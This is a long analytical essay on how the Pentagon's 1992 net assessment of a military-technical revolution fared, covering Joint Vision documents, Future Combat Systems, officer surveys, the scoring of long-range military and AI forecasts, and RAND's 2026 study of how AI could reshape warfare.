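In 1996 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued Joint Vision 2010, a "conceptual template" for using new technology. It set four goals for American forces by 2010: to outmaneuver any enemy ("dominant maneuver"), hit the right targets ("precision engagement"), receive supplies when they needed them ("focused logistics") and defend themselves against every kind of attack ("full-dimensional protection"). Mahnken and FitzSimonds (2003), in *The Limits of Transformation*, point out that the document prescribed no specific changes. Presentations of Joint Vision 2010 illustrated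 the future force with strike aircraft, the M-1 tank and the Nimitz-class aircraft carrier, which belong to three of Krepinevich's four sunset systems.

A successor, Joint Vision 2020, appeared in 2000. The historian Andrew Bacevich, a retired Army officer, reviewed it twenty years later in *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, published in The American Conservative. He said it did not address the services' roles, and thought its photographs of carriers, tanks and fighters reassured each service that it could carry on as before. He also connected its way of thinking to the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. This link is harder to establish, because he conceded that the military had not fully implemented the document when those wars began.

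Outside reviewers went further than the Joint Chiefs. In 1997 the Pentagon's four-yearly review promised to transform the armed forces, and Congress had also ordered a second opinion from a National Defense Panel. The panel wanted transformation to have the highest priority, with more experiments on equipment, operational concepts and the structure of forces. It favored lighter, more mobile and more lethal forces, and *The NDP and the Transformation Strategy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists stealth, speed, range and precision strike among the qualities it wanted. These preferences are very close to the 1992 description of sunrise systems, which is not surprising, because Krepinevich was one of the panel's nine members.

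ONA's best opportunity came in 2001. George W. Bush had campaigned on a promise to skip a generation of weapons, and Donald Rumsfeld, his secretary of defense, asked Marshall to review American strategy and the forces it required. The administration called its goal "transformation", a third name for nearly the same idea as the "military-technical revolution" and the "RMA". *Defense Transformation* (O'Rourke 2006), a report for Congress, defines it as "large-scale, discontinuous, and possibly disruptive changes" in weapons, concepts of operations and organization.

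The administration's early proposals included shrinking the force and canceling major weapons to pay for new ones. Members of Congress and senior officers objected, and the review the Pentagon published that September contained none of the radical changes officials had discussed. Bush returned to the subject after the attacks of September 11, warning the services that they would have to sacrifice some "pet projects". But defense budgets then rose so quickly that the services could usually pay for new equipment without giving up much of the old.

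### What the money bought

The services spent willingly on guided weapons. Krepinevich reported in *Issues in Science and Technology* that ten years after the Gulf War, nearly all American combat aircraft could carry them. The Air Force also tested whether sharing information made its fighters more effective. In 1993 and 1994 it equipped eighteen F-15s with a data link that let each pilot see what the others' sensors had found, and set them against F-15s whose pilots could only talk by radio. Mahnken (2001), in *Transforming the U.S. Armed Forces*, reports that the link multiplied the ratio of kills to losses by about 2.6.

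That is a large gain, though well short of the tenfold improvement that Krepinevich had thought possible from all the changes together. It was also easy for a pilot to accept, because a data link or a guided bomb makes a fighter more valuable, whereas an unmanned aircraft might replace it.

Mahnken found much less money going to equipment that could replace existing types. In 2001 the Air Force planned to spend nearly $70 billion on the F-22 fighter, and the services together planned to spend at least $200 billion on the Joint Strike Fighter. The budget for an unmanned combat aircraft was $126 million. This comparison is a little unfair because it sets the full cost of two fleets against early work on a prototype. But over two decades the Pentagon had spent only about $2 billion on unmanned aircraft, a tenth of what it spent on manned combat aircraft in one year. Congress passed a law calling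 for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010, and the Pentagon missed the target.

The Navy's spending was similar, with more than three-quarters of its fiscal year 2002 budget for major purchases going to submarines, carrier aircraft, large ships and other traditional equipment. It had also had a chance to build a ship much like the munitions "barge" that Krepinevich imagined in 1992. The Arsenal Ship was to be cheap, with a small crew and a great many missiles to fire at targets that other forces had found. The Navy's top admiral, Jeremy Boorda, supported it, as did the commandant of the Marine Corps and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

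Despite their support, the Navy cancelled the program in November 1997 for "insufficient funds", a year after listing it among its highest priorities. Some surface officers and aviators saw the ship as a threat to the carrier, and submariners wanted its mission for themselves. Members of Congress with carrier shipyards to protect also had reasons to oppose it. Boorda had moved the program to DARPA to keep it going, but he died in May 1996. The critics also had sincere doubts about the ship, which would have had little defense of its own, and nobody built one to test them.

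By the mid-2020s, the sunset systems had fared differently. The Army still relied on the Abrams tank. The Navy had 11 large carriers, slightly fewer than in 1992, and federal law required it to keep at least that many. The services planned to buy about 2,500 F-35s (formerly the Joint Strike Fighter). Satellites came closest to the forecast, as the Pentagon began launching large groups of small ones in 2023, but Krepinevich had expected that change to come last. He also expected old equipment to survive in a supporting role, which it can, but these budgets suggest that the services still regarded tanks, carriers and fighters as central.

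### The Army's Future Combat Systems

General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, went further than any other service chief of the period. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, the Army had lacked units that could both move quickly and hit hard. That October he announced that the Army should be able to send a brigade of 5,000 soldiers anywhere in the world within 96 hours, a division within 120 hours, and five divisions within 30 days.

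In the near-term part of his plan, the Army would equip several brigades with a wheeled armored vehicle of about 19 tons, later named the Stryker. It leased similar vehicles from Canada so that two brigades in Washington state could try out tactics before the Strykers arrived. This was close to the modest experimenting that Krepinevich had recommended. The Army sent its first Stryker brigade to Iraq in 2003.

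The distant part of the Army's plan was Future Combat Systems, a family of manned and unmanned vehicles, aircraft and sensors that would be joined by a network and replace tanks and self-propelled artillery. An Abrams weighs about 70 tons, but each new vehicle was to weigh no more than 20, so that the Air Force's most common transport plane could carry it. A vehicle that light cannot survive a hit from a tank's gun, so its crew would have to find the enemy through the network and fire first, from farther away. The Army was in effect relying on Krepinevich's "information gap" to protect its soldiers. If the network failed, or the enemy hid as well as Biddle thought a competent army could, the soldiers would have little other protection.

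The Army planned to choose a design by 2003, start production in 2010 and have the system in the field by 2012. Congress's auditors warned in 2001 that key technologies might not be ready in time. The Army's cost estimate rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion in 2006, and the Pentagon's independent analysts expected more than $200 billion. The vehicles grew to nearly 30 tons as designers added protection. Roadside bombs in Iraq were killing soldiers who never saw an enemy, a danger that long-range sensors did little to reduce. Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the vehicles, partly because the design did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. The whole program ended soon afterwards, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion.

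Krepinevich's list of past revolutions included no force that reorganized boldly around new technology and guessed wrong. The Army's Future Combat Systems is a good candidate. It had a determined sponsor and a great deal of money, so institutional resistance cannot explain its failure. The Army committed itself to a complete system before anyone had shown that the network could do what armor did. The 1992 assessment had advised against that sort of commitment, and Krepinevich deserves some credit for the warning. But the failure is a problem for the view that the services only needed to believe in the revolution, because the Army acted on that belief more ambitiously than the other services and got very little for its money.

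### What officers thought in 2000 and 2002

Mahnken and FitzSimonds, who had both worked at ONA, carried out the first large surveys of officers' views on the military-technical revolution. Between March and October 2000 they gave a written questionnaire to every student at seven military colleges, and about two-thirds (1,916 people) replied. Most were majors or officers of equivalent rank, and a few were civilians or foreign officers. Respondents rated 36 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the results below, those who neither agreed nor disagreed chose 4 (unsure).

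| Statement in the 2000 survey | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Forces with information-age technology, doctrine and organizations will have a substantial edge | 85% | 10% |
| Armored formations will be as important in 2020 as today | 51% | 34% |
| Manned aircraft will be as important in 2020 as today | 58% | 33% |
| US forces must change radically to compete with future adversaries | 47% | 41% |
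| US forces are already on a path to radical change | 48% | 33% |
| US forces will fully achieve the goals of Joint Vision 2010 by 2010 | 28% | 51% |
| My service should cut its force structure to invest in new approaches | 16% | 77% |
| My service should cut readiness to invest in new approaches | 9% | 87% |

Officers liked the idea of the revolution but did not want to make sacrifices for it. They most strongly rejected letting readiness fall, although that was part of the trade-off that had produced the weapons used in 1991. Their reaction is understandable, because some older officers had served in the hollow force that resulted. Many also thought radical change had already begun, in which case they had no reason to give anything up for it.

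Self-interest explains some of the answers. In the Army's armor branch, 72 percent of officers expected armored formations to be as important in 2020. But only 43 percent of Air Force officers said the same of manned aircraft, compared with 61 percent of Army officers. Discussions with small groups of officers suggested that Air Force officers were thinking of bombing and reconnaissance, which a drone might do, while soldiers and Marines were thinking of the aircraft that carried them and supported them in battle.

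The officers were less worried than ONA about future opponents. When asked to rank six future challenges, officers in every service put terrorism first and a "peer competitor" last. Their ranking was a better guide to the following decade than Marshall's concern about distant major rivals, which was the better guide to the decade after that.

A second survey, in September and October 2002, covered more than 2,500 officers at 14 colleges. *Tread-Heads or Technophiles?* (Mahnken and FitzSimonds, 2004) reports on the 962 from the Army. The share who thought US forces must change radically had risen from 48 to 58 percent. Most (64 percent) expected the Army to replace most of its heavy units with lighter ones within 20 years, but only 41 percent, and just 15 percent of armor officers, thought it should start doing so. Many officers seem to have believed what their leaders told them about the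 Army's future without being convinced that the change was wise. They had particular doubts about the network, and 72 percent thought that information systems were highly vulnerable to enemy countermeasures.

Opinion changed most on missiles. In 2000, only 8 percent of Army officers thought future enemies would be able to use missiles to destroy ports and airfields. In 2002, 73 percent thought some enemies would probably be able to deny the United States the use of such places. The new wording made it easier to agree, but it cannot explain the whole change, because 36 of 44 officers in the discussion groups had already agreed with the original statement in the autumn of 2001, two to three weeks after September 11. The groups were small, but they suggest that the attack changed more officers' minds within a month than nearly a decade of writing about the RMA had.

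Surveys like these have serious limits as evidence about the assessment. Nobody had asked the same questions before July 1992, so there is no baseline, and the answers do not show where officers got their opinions. The questionnaire also did not define "radical". Some Army officers thought a new armored vehicle would qualify, while some in the Air Force thought only of removing people from the system altogether. The survey report describes Army and Marine officers as the most doubtful about the need for radical change in 2000, but in its own figures the Marines were the most in favor, at 56 percent, and the Navy the least, at 41 percent.

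Accepting an idea does not make it correct. In 2002, 63 percent of Army officers thought that lighter, networked vehicles would probably replace tanks like the Abrams by 2020, but this did not happen.

### How much of this ONA caused

ONA's influence is easiest to trace in the vocabulary. Marshall had wanted the study to create a shared vocabulary, and it did. In 1994, two years after the assessment, Lesser, an Army colonel, defined an RMA in almost the same words as Krepinevich's original. He also adopted ONA's insistence that technology alone was not enough.

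The general enthusiasm is harder to credit to him. Mahnken and FitzSimonds also read 345 articles on military innovation in eight professional journals from between 1990 and 2000. Favorable articles outnumbered skeptical ones in 1991, the year before ONA circulated its study. The numbers for a single year are small, but they fit the obvious explanation that officers had just watched guided weapons help defeat Iraq.

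In a 2010 article on the office's role, Rosen, a political scientist who once worked for Marshall, asks why Marshall saw a possible break with the past where many other officials saw steady improvement. He attributes this partly to Marshall's work on Soviet nuclear doctrine and the intelligence he had seen on Soviet military thinking in the 1970s and 1980s. Rosen concludes that the Gulf War was not a major factor in Marshall's thinking and may have inhibited more innovative thinking in the American military as a whole.

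His conclusion seems at odds with the covering memo, in which Marshall said Desert Storm played a major role in creating the consensus of 1992. But they can both be true, because the victory persuaded officers that the new weapons worked and also suggested that their existing forces were the right ones to use them. An officer who drew both lessons would welcome the assessment and then buy more fighters, which is roughly what the Air Force did.

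Rosen used no internal ONA documents and says that parts of his article are speculation. He can explain why Marshall believed in the revolution better than he can measure what that belief accomplished. The evidence on the assessment's reception also has a broader weakness, because former ONA staff produced so much of it. Krepinevich, FitzSimonds, van Tol, Mahnken and Rosen were all insiders, though they were well informed and several were candid about the office's failures.

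ONA influenced what people in Washington thought the Pentagon should do much more than it influenced what the Pentagon did. If ONA had never written the assessment, the services would probably have bought much the same weapons. They had practical reasons to want bombs that worked through cloud, and Admiral William Owens, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was promoting his own plan to link sensors and weapons in a "system of systems". But officials would have talked less about new concepts and organizations, and the National Defense Panel and Rumsfeld's advisers might have asked for less.

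### Sponsors, careers and money for experiments

The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) had few means of turning its diagnosis into action. It could pay for research and hold workshops and war games. ONA's *Dominating Maneuver Workshop VI Summary Report* describes one series from the 1990s in which the results of each event shaped the questions for the next. Participants worked on problems such as how to combine precision strike with movement on the ground. Such games are a cheap way to find ideas, but only one of the armed services can form a brigade to test them.

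The services also controlled careers. FitzSimonds and van Tol describe how, after the First World War, the young Dwight Eisenhower wrote an article on new ways to use tanks. The chief of infantry told him his ideas were dangerous and threatened him with a court-martial if he published anything against official doctrine. By contrast, Major Earl Ellis could develop the Marine Corps' ideas about landing on defended beaches because its commandant, John Lejeune, supported him.

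Officers in 2002 still saw innovation as a risk to their careers. Only 24 percent of Army officers thought that people who took innovative risks were promoted as readily as those who did not, the lowest figure for any service. Most were unsure, perhaps because they had met few innovators. Mahnken found that the Air Force counted a tour with a drone squadron as a nonflying assignment. The service had to promise pilots a chance to fly a new type of aircraft afterwards to get them to accept one.

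The third obstacle was funding for experiments. Mahnken proposed that the secretary of defense reserve a significant part of the procurement budget for innovative programs, and that the Navy buy one squadron of small, fast coastal warships as a test unit. The Navy instead bought a larger design, the littoral combat ship, in quantity, and retired several of them after less than ten years of service. A trial squadron might have revealed their problems at much lower cost.

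The Marine Corps shows that a service can change when its own leader wants it to. In 2000, 94 percent of the Marine officers surveyed opposed cutting their force structure to pay for new approaches. Their commandant, General David Berger, made such cuts in 2020, 28 years after the assessment and five years after Marshall left office. He gave up all the Corps' tanks and planned to cut about 12,000 people to buy missiles and drones for small units that could fight on islands within range of Chinese weapons. Several retired generals campaigned against him, but he went ahead because he controlled the Corps' plans, could spend the savings on its new weapons, and had a specific opponent to prepare for.

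## How accurate long-range military forecasts proved when scored

In the 1990s many writers predicted how armies would fight in 2020, and two later reviews checked those predictions. The reviews give a standard for judging the 1992 assessment, whose accuracy is less impressive if most forecasts of its time also came true.

### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that the forecasts it scored were 76 percent accurate on average. Kott was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director. They searched publications from 1990 to 2000 and chose five sources: a report by Michael Vickers for CSBA, Krepinevich's think tank; a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution; papers from an Army study of future war; a news magazine article; and a thriller by Ralph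 Peters, an Army intelligence officer.

From these they took 81 statements, mostly about ground warfare. They excluded statements that were too vague to check, and those about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or purely naval or air technology. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a forecast that a technology might arrive if research went well became a forecast that it would arrive. This put careful forecasters at a disadvantage, but it gave the judges definite claims to score.

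Kott and Perconti left out the 1992 assessment. They called its predictions "insightful and prescient" but said that it gave no specific time horizon.

Ten senior Army scientists scored only the statements in their own fields, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any advanced country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti reasoned that armies often buy a new weapon only when a war makes them need it, and they wanted to judge the technology separately from the politics. That is sensible, but their standard is much easier to meet than Krepinevich's definition of a revolution, because an army with a few experimental robots could meet it without having changed how it fights.

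Some of the statements were also close to certain when written. One was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Another was that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in 1991. A third was that there would be laser-guided tank munitions, but Soviet tanks had been able to fire laser-guided missiles through their guns since the 1980s. The study does not compare its results with those of a forecaster who assumed that existing trends would continue, so it is difficult to say how much skill the 76 percent reflects.

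A 2013 review by Fye and colleagues found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. The gap between this result and Kott and Perconti's is partly due to how the studies treated time. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast could be off by no more than six years, while Kott and Perconti only required it to happen by a deadline. Together, the results suggest that people are much better at predicting what will become possible than when, and ONA's shifting dates for the revolution fit that pattern.

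Forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. Average accuracy was 95 percent for sensors, 94 percent for cyber and electronic warfare, and 81 percent for command and control. It was 75 percent for weapons that fire beyond the line of sight, about two-thirds for vehicles and protection, and only 50 percent for weapons that hit targets in direct view. Overall, the information technologies scored 87 percent and the physical ones 65 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found the same pattern. The review suggested that the price and power of computers were already following steady trends in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

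Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that nobody had forecast. They acknowledge that failing to forecast a technology can be as serious as making a false prediction, since a country may face an enemy with a weapon it never considered.

Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, uses the study to argue that the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for its Future Combat Systems was decades away. At least one writer came close to predicting this. In a book published in 2000, as the Army was starting the program, O'Hanlon forecast that tanks in 2020 would be no lighter than in the 1990s. The Army's own study of future war predicted much lighter vehicles with more firepower. The Army therefore had conflicting forecasts, and it could not have used an average accuracy of 76 percent to decide which one to believe.

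### O'Hanlon's 29 technologies

O'Hanlon was a skeptic in the 1990s debate over the revolution in military affairs. Supporters often pointed to the rapid improvement of computers and argued that rockets, vehicles and other equipment were starting to advance at a similar pace. He tested this claim by estimating how far physics and the laboratory work of the time would let each of 29 technologies advance by 2020. He called progress "moderate" if it meant an improvement of up to a few tens of percent, "high" if it meant roughly 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" if it let forces do important things they could not previously attempt.

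Eighteen years later O'Hanlon, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, graded the results himself.

| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Unchanged in 2018 | Revised in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 (computer hardware and software) | None |
| High | 8 | None | 7 down to moderate; robotics up to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | Missiles and radar up to high |

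He gave himself an A-minus for getting 19 of 29 forecasts right, which is generous. A simple count of correct answers also rewards caution, because most technologies change slowly. By his own revised grades, a forecaster who had predicted "moderate" change for every technology would have got 24 right but missed the changes that mattered most, in computers and robotics.

The slow technologies were easy to forecast because major weapons take about twenty years to develop. The F-35 fighter, the Virginia-class submarine and the Ford-class aircraft carrier were all in development by 2000. Physics ruled out some of the bolder predictions, such as the claim that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, because water absorbs light and nearly all radio waves within a couple of hundred meters.

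Robotics was much harder to forecast. O'Hanlon had expected rapid progress, but he underestimated the effect of combining small computers, sensors and communications in one cheap aircraft because he looked at each technology separately. He also could not have known that the attacks of September 11 would lead American forces to search for small groups of people across the Middle East, a job that suited drones well. He concludes that forecasting individual technologies is easier than predicting how military organizations will combine them.

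That conclusion favors ONA's approach in one respect, because Krepinevich's definition of a revolution already required such a combination. But that requirement also meant he was attempting the kind of forecast people are worst at.

O'Hanlon's other large miss was the vulnerability of military computers to attack, which was not among his 29 technologies. He thinks it may be the most consequential development of the period. He had correctly predicted that computers would improve enormously, but not that armed forces would put them into nearly everything without protecting them. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that almost no major American weapon had computer systems anyone could confidently vouch for. A retired Army general told O'Hanlon that the Army often lost track of its supplies in 1991 and tracked them much better in 2003, but might do worse than in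 either war if a future enemy disabled its networks.

Other forecasters anticipated more of this. Vickers predicted in 1996 that computer viruses would reach and destroy distant machines, and that attackers would feed false information into an enemy's systems. Krepinevich's 1992 warning about fragile networks and the advantage of striking first was also more accurate here than O'Hanlon's list, although Krepinevich wrote more about missiles and electronic attack than about hacking.

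O'Hanlon wrote in 2018 that drones and small satellites had changed important but "niche" areas of warfare and had generally not displaced older systems. Within a few years, small drones were causing most Russian equipment losses in Ukraine. His skepticism about a broad revolution was reasonable for the period he was grading, but the result depended partly on when he graded it.

### The 1992 assessment claim by claim

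The same applies to any score for Krepinevich, including the one below. That score covers the thirteen checkable claims in his assessment and uses evidence up to December 2026, or up to an earlier date if the claim names one. The grades follow four rules.

- **Right:** the main outcome happened, and within the stated period if there was one.
- **Partly right:** one important part happened and another did not, or the only good evidence covers part of the claim.
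- **Wrong:** the predicted change had not happened, or the opposite had.
- **Too vague:** the claim has no agreed measure, or its wording allows for almost any outcome.

For Russia's resources, the table uses estimates from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending.

| Claim | Grade | Outcome and source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The transition would last until 2002 to 2012, "or longer" | Too vague | Watts wrote in 2007 that two rival reconnaissance-strike complexes had not yet appeared, but "or longer" covers any delay |
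| 2. Capabilities might rise tenfold | Too vague | There is no agreed unit; Mahnken reports a gain of about 2.6 times from one data link |
| 3. Tanks would move to a supporting role | Partly right | Watling and Reynolds credit drones with most Russian equipment losses in Ukraine, but both armies still wanted tanks |
| 4. Manned aircraft would become less central | Partly right | O'Hanlon rates progress in robotics as revolutionary but finds that older systems mostly kept their place |
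| 5. Carriers and large warships would become less central | Wrong | O'Hanlon lists the new Ford-class carrier among the main weapons of 2020 |
| 6. Large satellites would give way to small, numerous ones | Right | O'Hanlon reports that small satellites had become much more widespread, and the Pentagon has since bought them in large groups |
| 7. Advanced forces would attack targets across a whole theater at once | Right | Newsweek reports more than 1,000 American strikes on Iran in 24 hours |
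| 8. Germany and Japan could already compete; China might fully compete by about 2012 | Partly right | O'Hanlon names China first among the new competitors, then Russia, and neither Germany nor Japan |
| 9. Russia would lack the resources to compete until at least 2002 | Right | SIPRI's figures put Russian military spending in 2000 at about 3 percent of American spending |
| 10. A "streetfighter" state would be the most formidable threat until 2012 | Partly right | O'Hanlon finds that insurgents and terrorists remained very difficult opponents, but most did not belong to a state |
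| 11. An advanced power using Cold War methods would struggle against a well-armed regional opponent by 2002 to 2007 | Partly right | Russia's war in Ukraine fits, as Watling and Reynolds describe it, but it came 15 years later |
| 12. Organizational change would be hardest, and joint doctrine would replace service doctrine | Partly right | Mahnken and FitzSimonds found strong resistance to giving up forces; the services still write their own doctrine |
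| 13. Military technology would increasingly appear first in the commercial sector | Right | O'Hanlon describes civilian computing as a main source of military change |

Four claims were right, six partly right, one wrong and two too vague to grade. Several of these grades are debatable. Someone who puts more weight on Ukraine's success in the Black Sea could call the forecast about large warships partly right. It counts as wrong here because Krepinevich predicted that these ships would play a smaller role as well as become more vulnerable, and the United States and China have both kept building carriers.

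The forecasts about the four sunset systems and the ranking of competitors seem to be ONA's own rather than the Soviets'. Of these five claims, one was right, three were partly right and one was wrong. That is a respectable result for forecasts made in 1992, but a defense secretary who relied on them would have overestimated Germany and Japan as military competitors and underestimated the importance of carriers.

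The assessment's pattern of success is close to the one Kott and Perconti found. Krepinevich did best on linking sensors to weapons and worst on ships. Some of his more detailed sketches of equipment, which he offered as speculation and which are not in the table, also did badly. He imagined fleets of small, fast vessels riding partly on a cushion of air, with a few support ships, but no major navy has reorganized itself that way. He also expected weapons that disable without destroying to become much more important. Jamming did become more important, but O'Hanlon found that soldiers still relied on ordinary weapons in almost every situation where a nonlethal one might have helped.

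The assessment scores 7 out of 13, or 54 percent, with half marks for partly right claims and none for vague ones. This score is not directly comparable with the 76 percent in Kott and Perconti's study, because the table mostly scores whether armed forces changed, while their judges assessed only whether a technology existed. Under their rule, Krepinevich's predictions of drones, long-range missiles and small satellites would all count as correct, as would many of the predictions in a news magazine and a thriller. ONA wrote before most of the other forecasters and may have influenced some of them, but good predictions about military technology were fairly common in the 1990s.

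### ONA's less successful forecasts

By 2014 the 1992 assessment was the only one of ONA's roughly 25 net assessments that the Pentagon had declassified, according to The National Interest. People who praise the office's foresight are therefore mostly judging it by one study, which its author and his former boss chose to publish ten years after it was written. They would have been less likely to publish it if its forecasts had proved wrong. CSBA, the publisher, also had an interest in ONA's reputation, because the office reportedly provided about 40 percent of CSBA's budget by 2014.

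We know about some of ONA's other forecasts from its critics. *The Man From ONA*, a hostile profile of Marshall published in The Nation in about 1999, describes a 1991 report that said North Korea could wipe out Seoul within ten days and that American forces could do little about it. This forecast can't be scored because the war did not happen. The article treats North Korea's later famine as proof that the report was wrong, but a country can still fire artillery during a famine.

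The office's work on China is easier to judge. In the mid-1990s an ONA study concluded that China would soon be able to defeat the United States in a regional war. This was too early, since China could do little to threaten the two carrier groups that the United States sent toward Taiwan during a crisis in March 1996. A RAND report for the office estimated Chinese defense spending at about $140 billion a year, more than double other high estimates and around half the American budget. That figure is hard to believe, since Chinese soldiers mostly carried 25-year-old weapons.

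The Nation dismissed ONA's warnings about China and called the country's capabilities "modest". That was accurate in 1999, but the dismissal has held up less well than the warnings. ONA identified the right rival but misjudged how quickly it would become dangerous. Its work on the military-technical revolution also predicted the direction of change well but the timing poorly.

ONA's record on the Soviet Union is the most disputed. An obituary in Air & Space Forces Magazine credits Marshall with foreseeing that the Cold War would bankrupt the Soviet Union and cause its collapse, but The Nation reports that his associates could not remember him expressing such views. In 1972, a year before ONA opened, he wrote that the arms competition with the Soviets would be "for planning purposes, endless", but it ended less than twenty years later. The National Interest adds that he consistently thought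 the Soviets used their military resources more efficiently than the United States did, which was wrong.

A planning assumption is not quite a prediction, and Marshall did know about Soviet weaknesses. Émigré interviews he sponsored had revealed ethnic divisions and serious demographic problems in the Soviet army, but knowing about these problems is far from predicting the country's collapse. The Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy's *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988) lists Marshall among the chairmen of its working groups. For the group he led with Charles Wolf, RAND estimated economic and military trends up to 2010 for 15 countries, including the Soviet Union and West Germany, neither of which existed by the end of 1991.

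In his foreword to the 2002 edition of the assessment, Marshall also predicted that the next wave of change would come from "the biological and human sciences" and was likely to affect military operations significantly. That forecast has not done well so far. O'Hanlon, who had made a similar prediction in 2000, found in 2018 that biology had changed warfare very little. Marshall gave no date, so he may still be right.

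The National Interest also blames Marshall's preoccupation with China and new technology for his neglect of terrorism before 2001. This is a little unfair to the 1992 assessment, which included terrorism among the methods of a streetfighter state. But Krepinevich saw terrorism as a tool of hostile governments, so his description did not cover a group like al-Qaeda.

Most of these examples come from people who disliked Marshall, so they are no more representative than the successes his admirers remember. Without the other assessments, nobody outside the Pentagon can work out how often ONA was right. The 1992 study is an example of the office's best work.

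### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasts are easier to score than military ones because many predict results on a published test by a fixed date. Most of the longer-range AI forecasts underestimated how fast progress would be.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model at the time scored about 7 percent. They expected the best score to reach 52 percent by June 2025. A Google model reached 50 percent in June 2022, three years before that date.

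The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, asking specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, about AI and other subjects. It published the first scores in 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. Across this question and three other AI tests, both groups had thought the actual results unlikely, but the specialists did better, giving them an average probability of about 25 percent compared with the superforecasters' 10 percent or so.

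AI researchers underestimated progress in mathematics too. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The typical respondent thought it would take more than twenty years for AI to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People had guided some of that work, so it might not all count under a strict reading of the survey question.

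A few forecasters erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described very rapid progress toward systems that could automate AI research. When they checked their predictions for 2025 in early 2026, they found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 percent as fast as they had expected. That result covers only the first few months of the scenario, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

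The errors about AI also show a weakness in how Kott and Perconti scored military forecasts. The superforecasters' typical estimate for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035. "By 2035" would be correct under a rule that counts a forecast as true if the technology exists by the stated date, although it was ten years too late to be useful. For a defense office, expecting a technology too late is usually more dangerous than expecting it too early. ONA made the less dangerous mistake in 1992, when it expected the revolution to mature sooner than it did, and the Pentagon had years to adjust.

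## Expert studies and war games on AGI and warfare

Work on what AGI would do to war consists mostly of expert judgment, simple models and games, because nobody can yet score predictions about it the way forecasters can score a prediction that AI will pass a certain test by a certain date. Much of this work comes from RAND, where Marshall worked before he led ONA.

### RAND's four competitions

The closest counterpart to the 1992 assessment is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND published in January 2026. They call it a preliminary assessment, the same label Krepinevich used. They examine how AI would change each of the four "building block" contests into which they divide warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense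 against cyber defense.

As ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains, they made the generous assumption that, with AI, human brainpower was no longer a bottleneck. This let them look for what would still limit an army, without forecasting when AI would get that good.

RAND's most provocative finding is that AI favors quantity. The Soviet theorists had expected quality to matter far more than numbers, and the Pentagon has spent decades buying small fleets of very expensive aircraft, such as the F-35 at about $80 million each. RAND argues against this emphasis on quality using equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War. If every aircraft can shoot at every enemy aircraft, a side's strength equals the quality of its aircraft multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because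 a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose that 300 robotic fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, fight 950 cheaper drones. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have one of 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D. The RAND team thinks this is probably about as large an advantage as anyone can get over a capable opponent.

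A side with three times as many aircraft could therefore offset a ninefold advantage in quality, but in the past it usually had to spend more in total than its opponent. A robotic fighter like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie needs no cockpit or pilot training. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a Valkyrie, so three Valkyries would cost about a third less than one J-20.

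Ukraine offers some support for the claim that AI makes cheap weapons good enough. Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, tells Schneider in *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that an average Ukrainian pilot hits with perhaps 15 to 20 percent of small explosive drones and an elite pilot with up to 75 percent. When AI steers the drone over the last few hundred meters, he says, a pilot with about half an hour of training hits with more than 80 percent. That figure is probably a best case, because he was describing what he had seen from the groups that build the guidance. Even half that rate would be a large gain for a poorly trained army.

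### Hiders and finders again

Krepinevich thought a finder with a large enough lead in information would probably beat a hider. The RAND team gives the hider a better chance. It expects armies to build "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate deception. Such a system could direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real units on purpose to add to the confusion.

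Krepinevich's hiders also used decoys, jamming and constant movement, so the new element is coordination. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team notes that famous deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs. An AI system could plan deception continuously for a whole army.

RAND gives two reasons why better AI would not find everything. First, combining data from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method always solves large cases both exactly and quickly. Second, even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it does not have.

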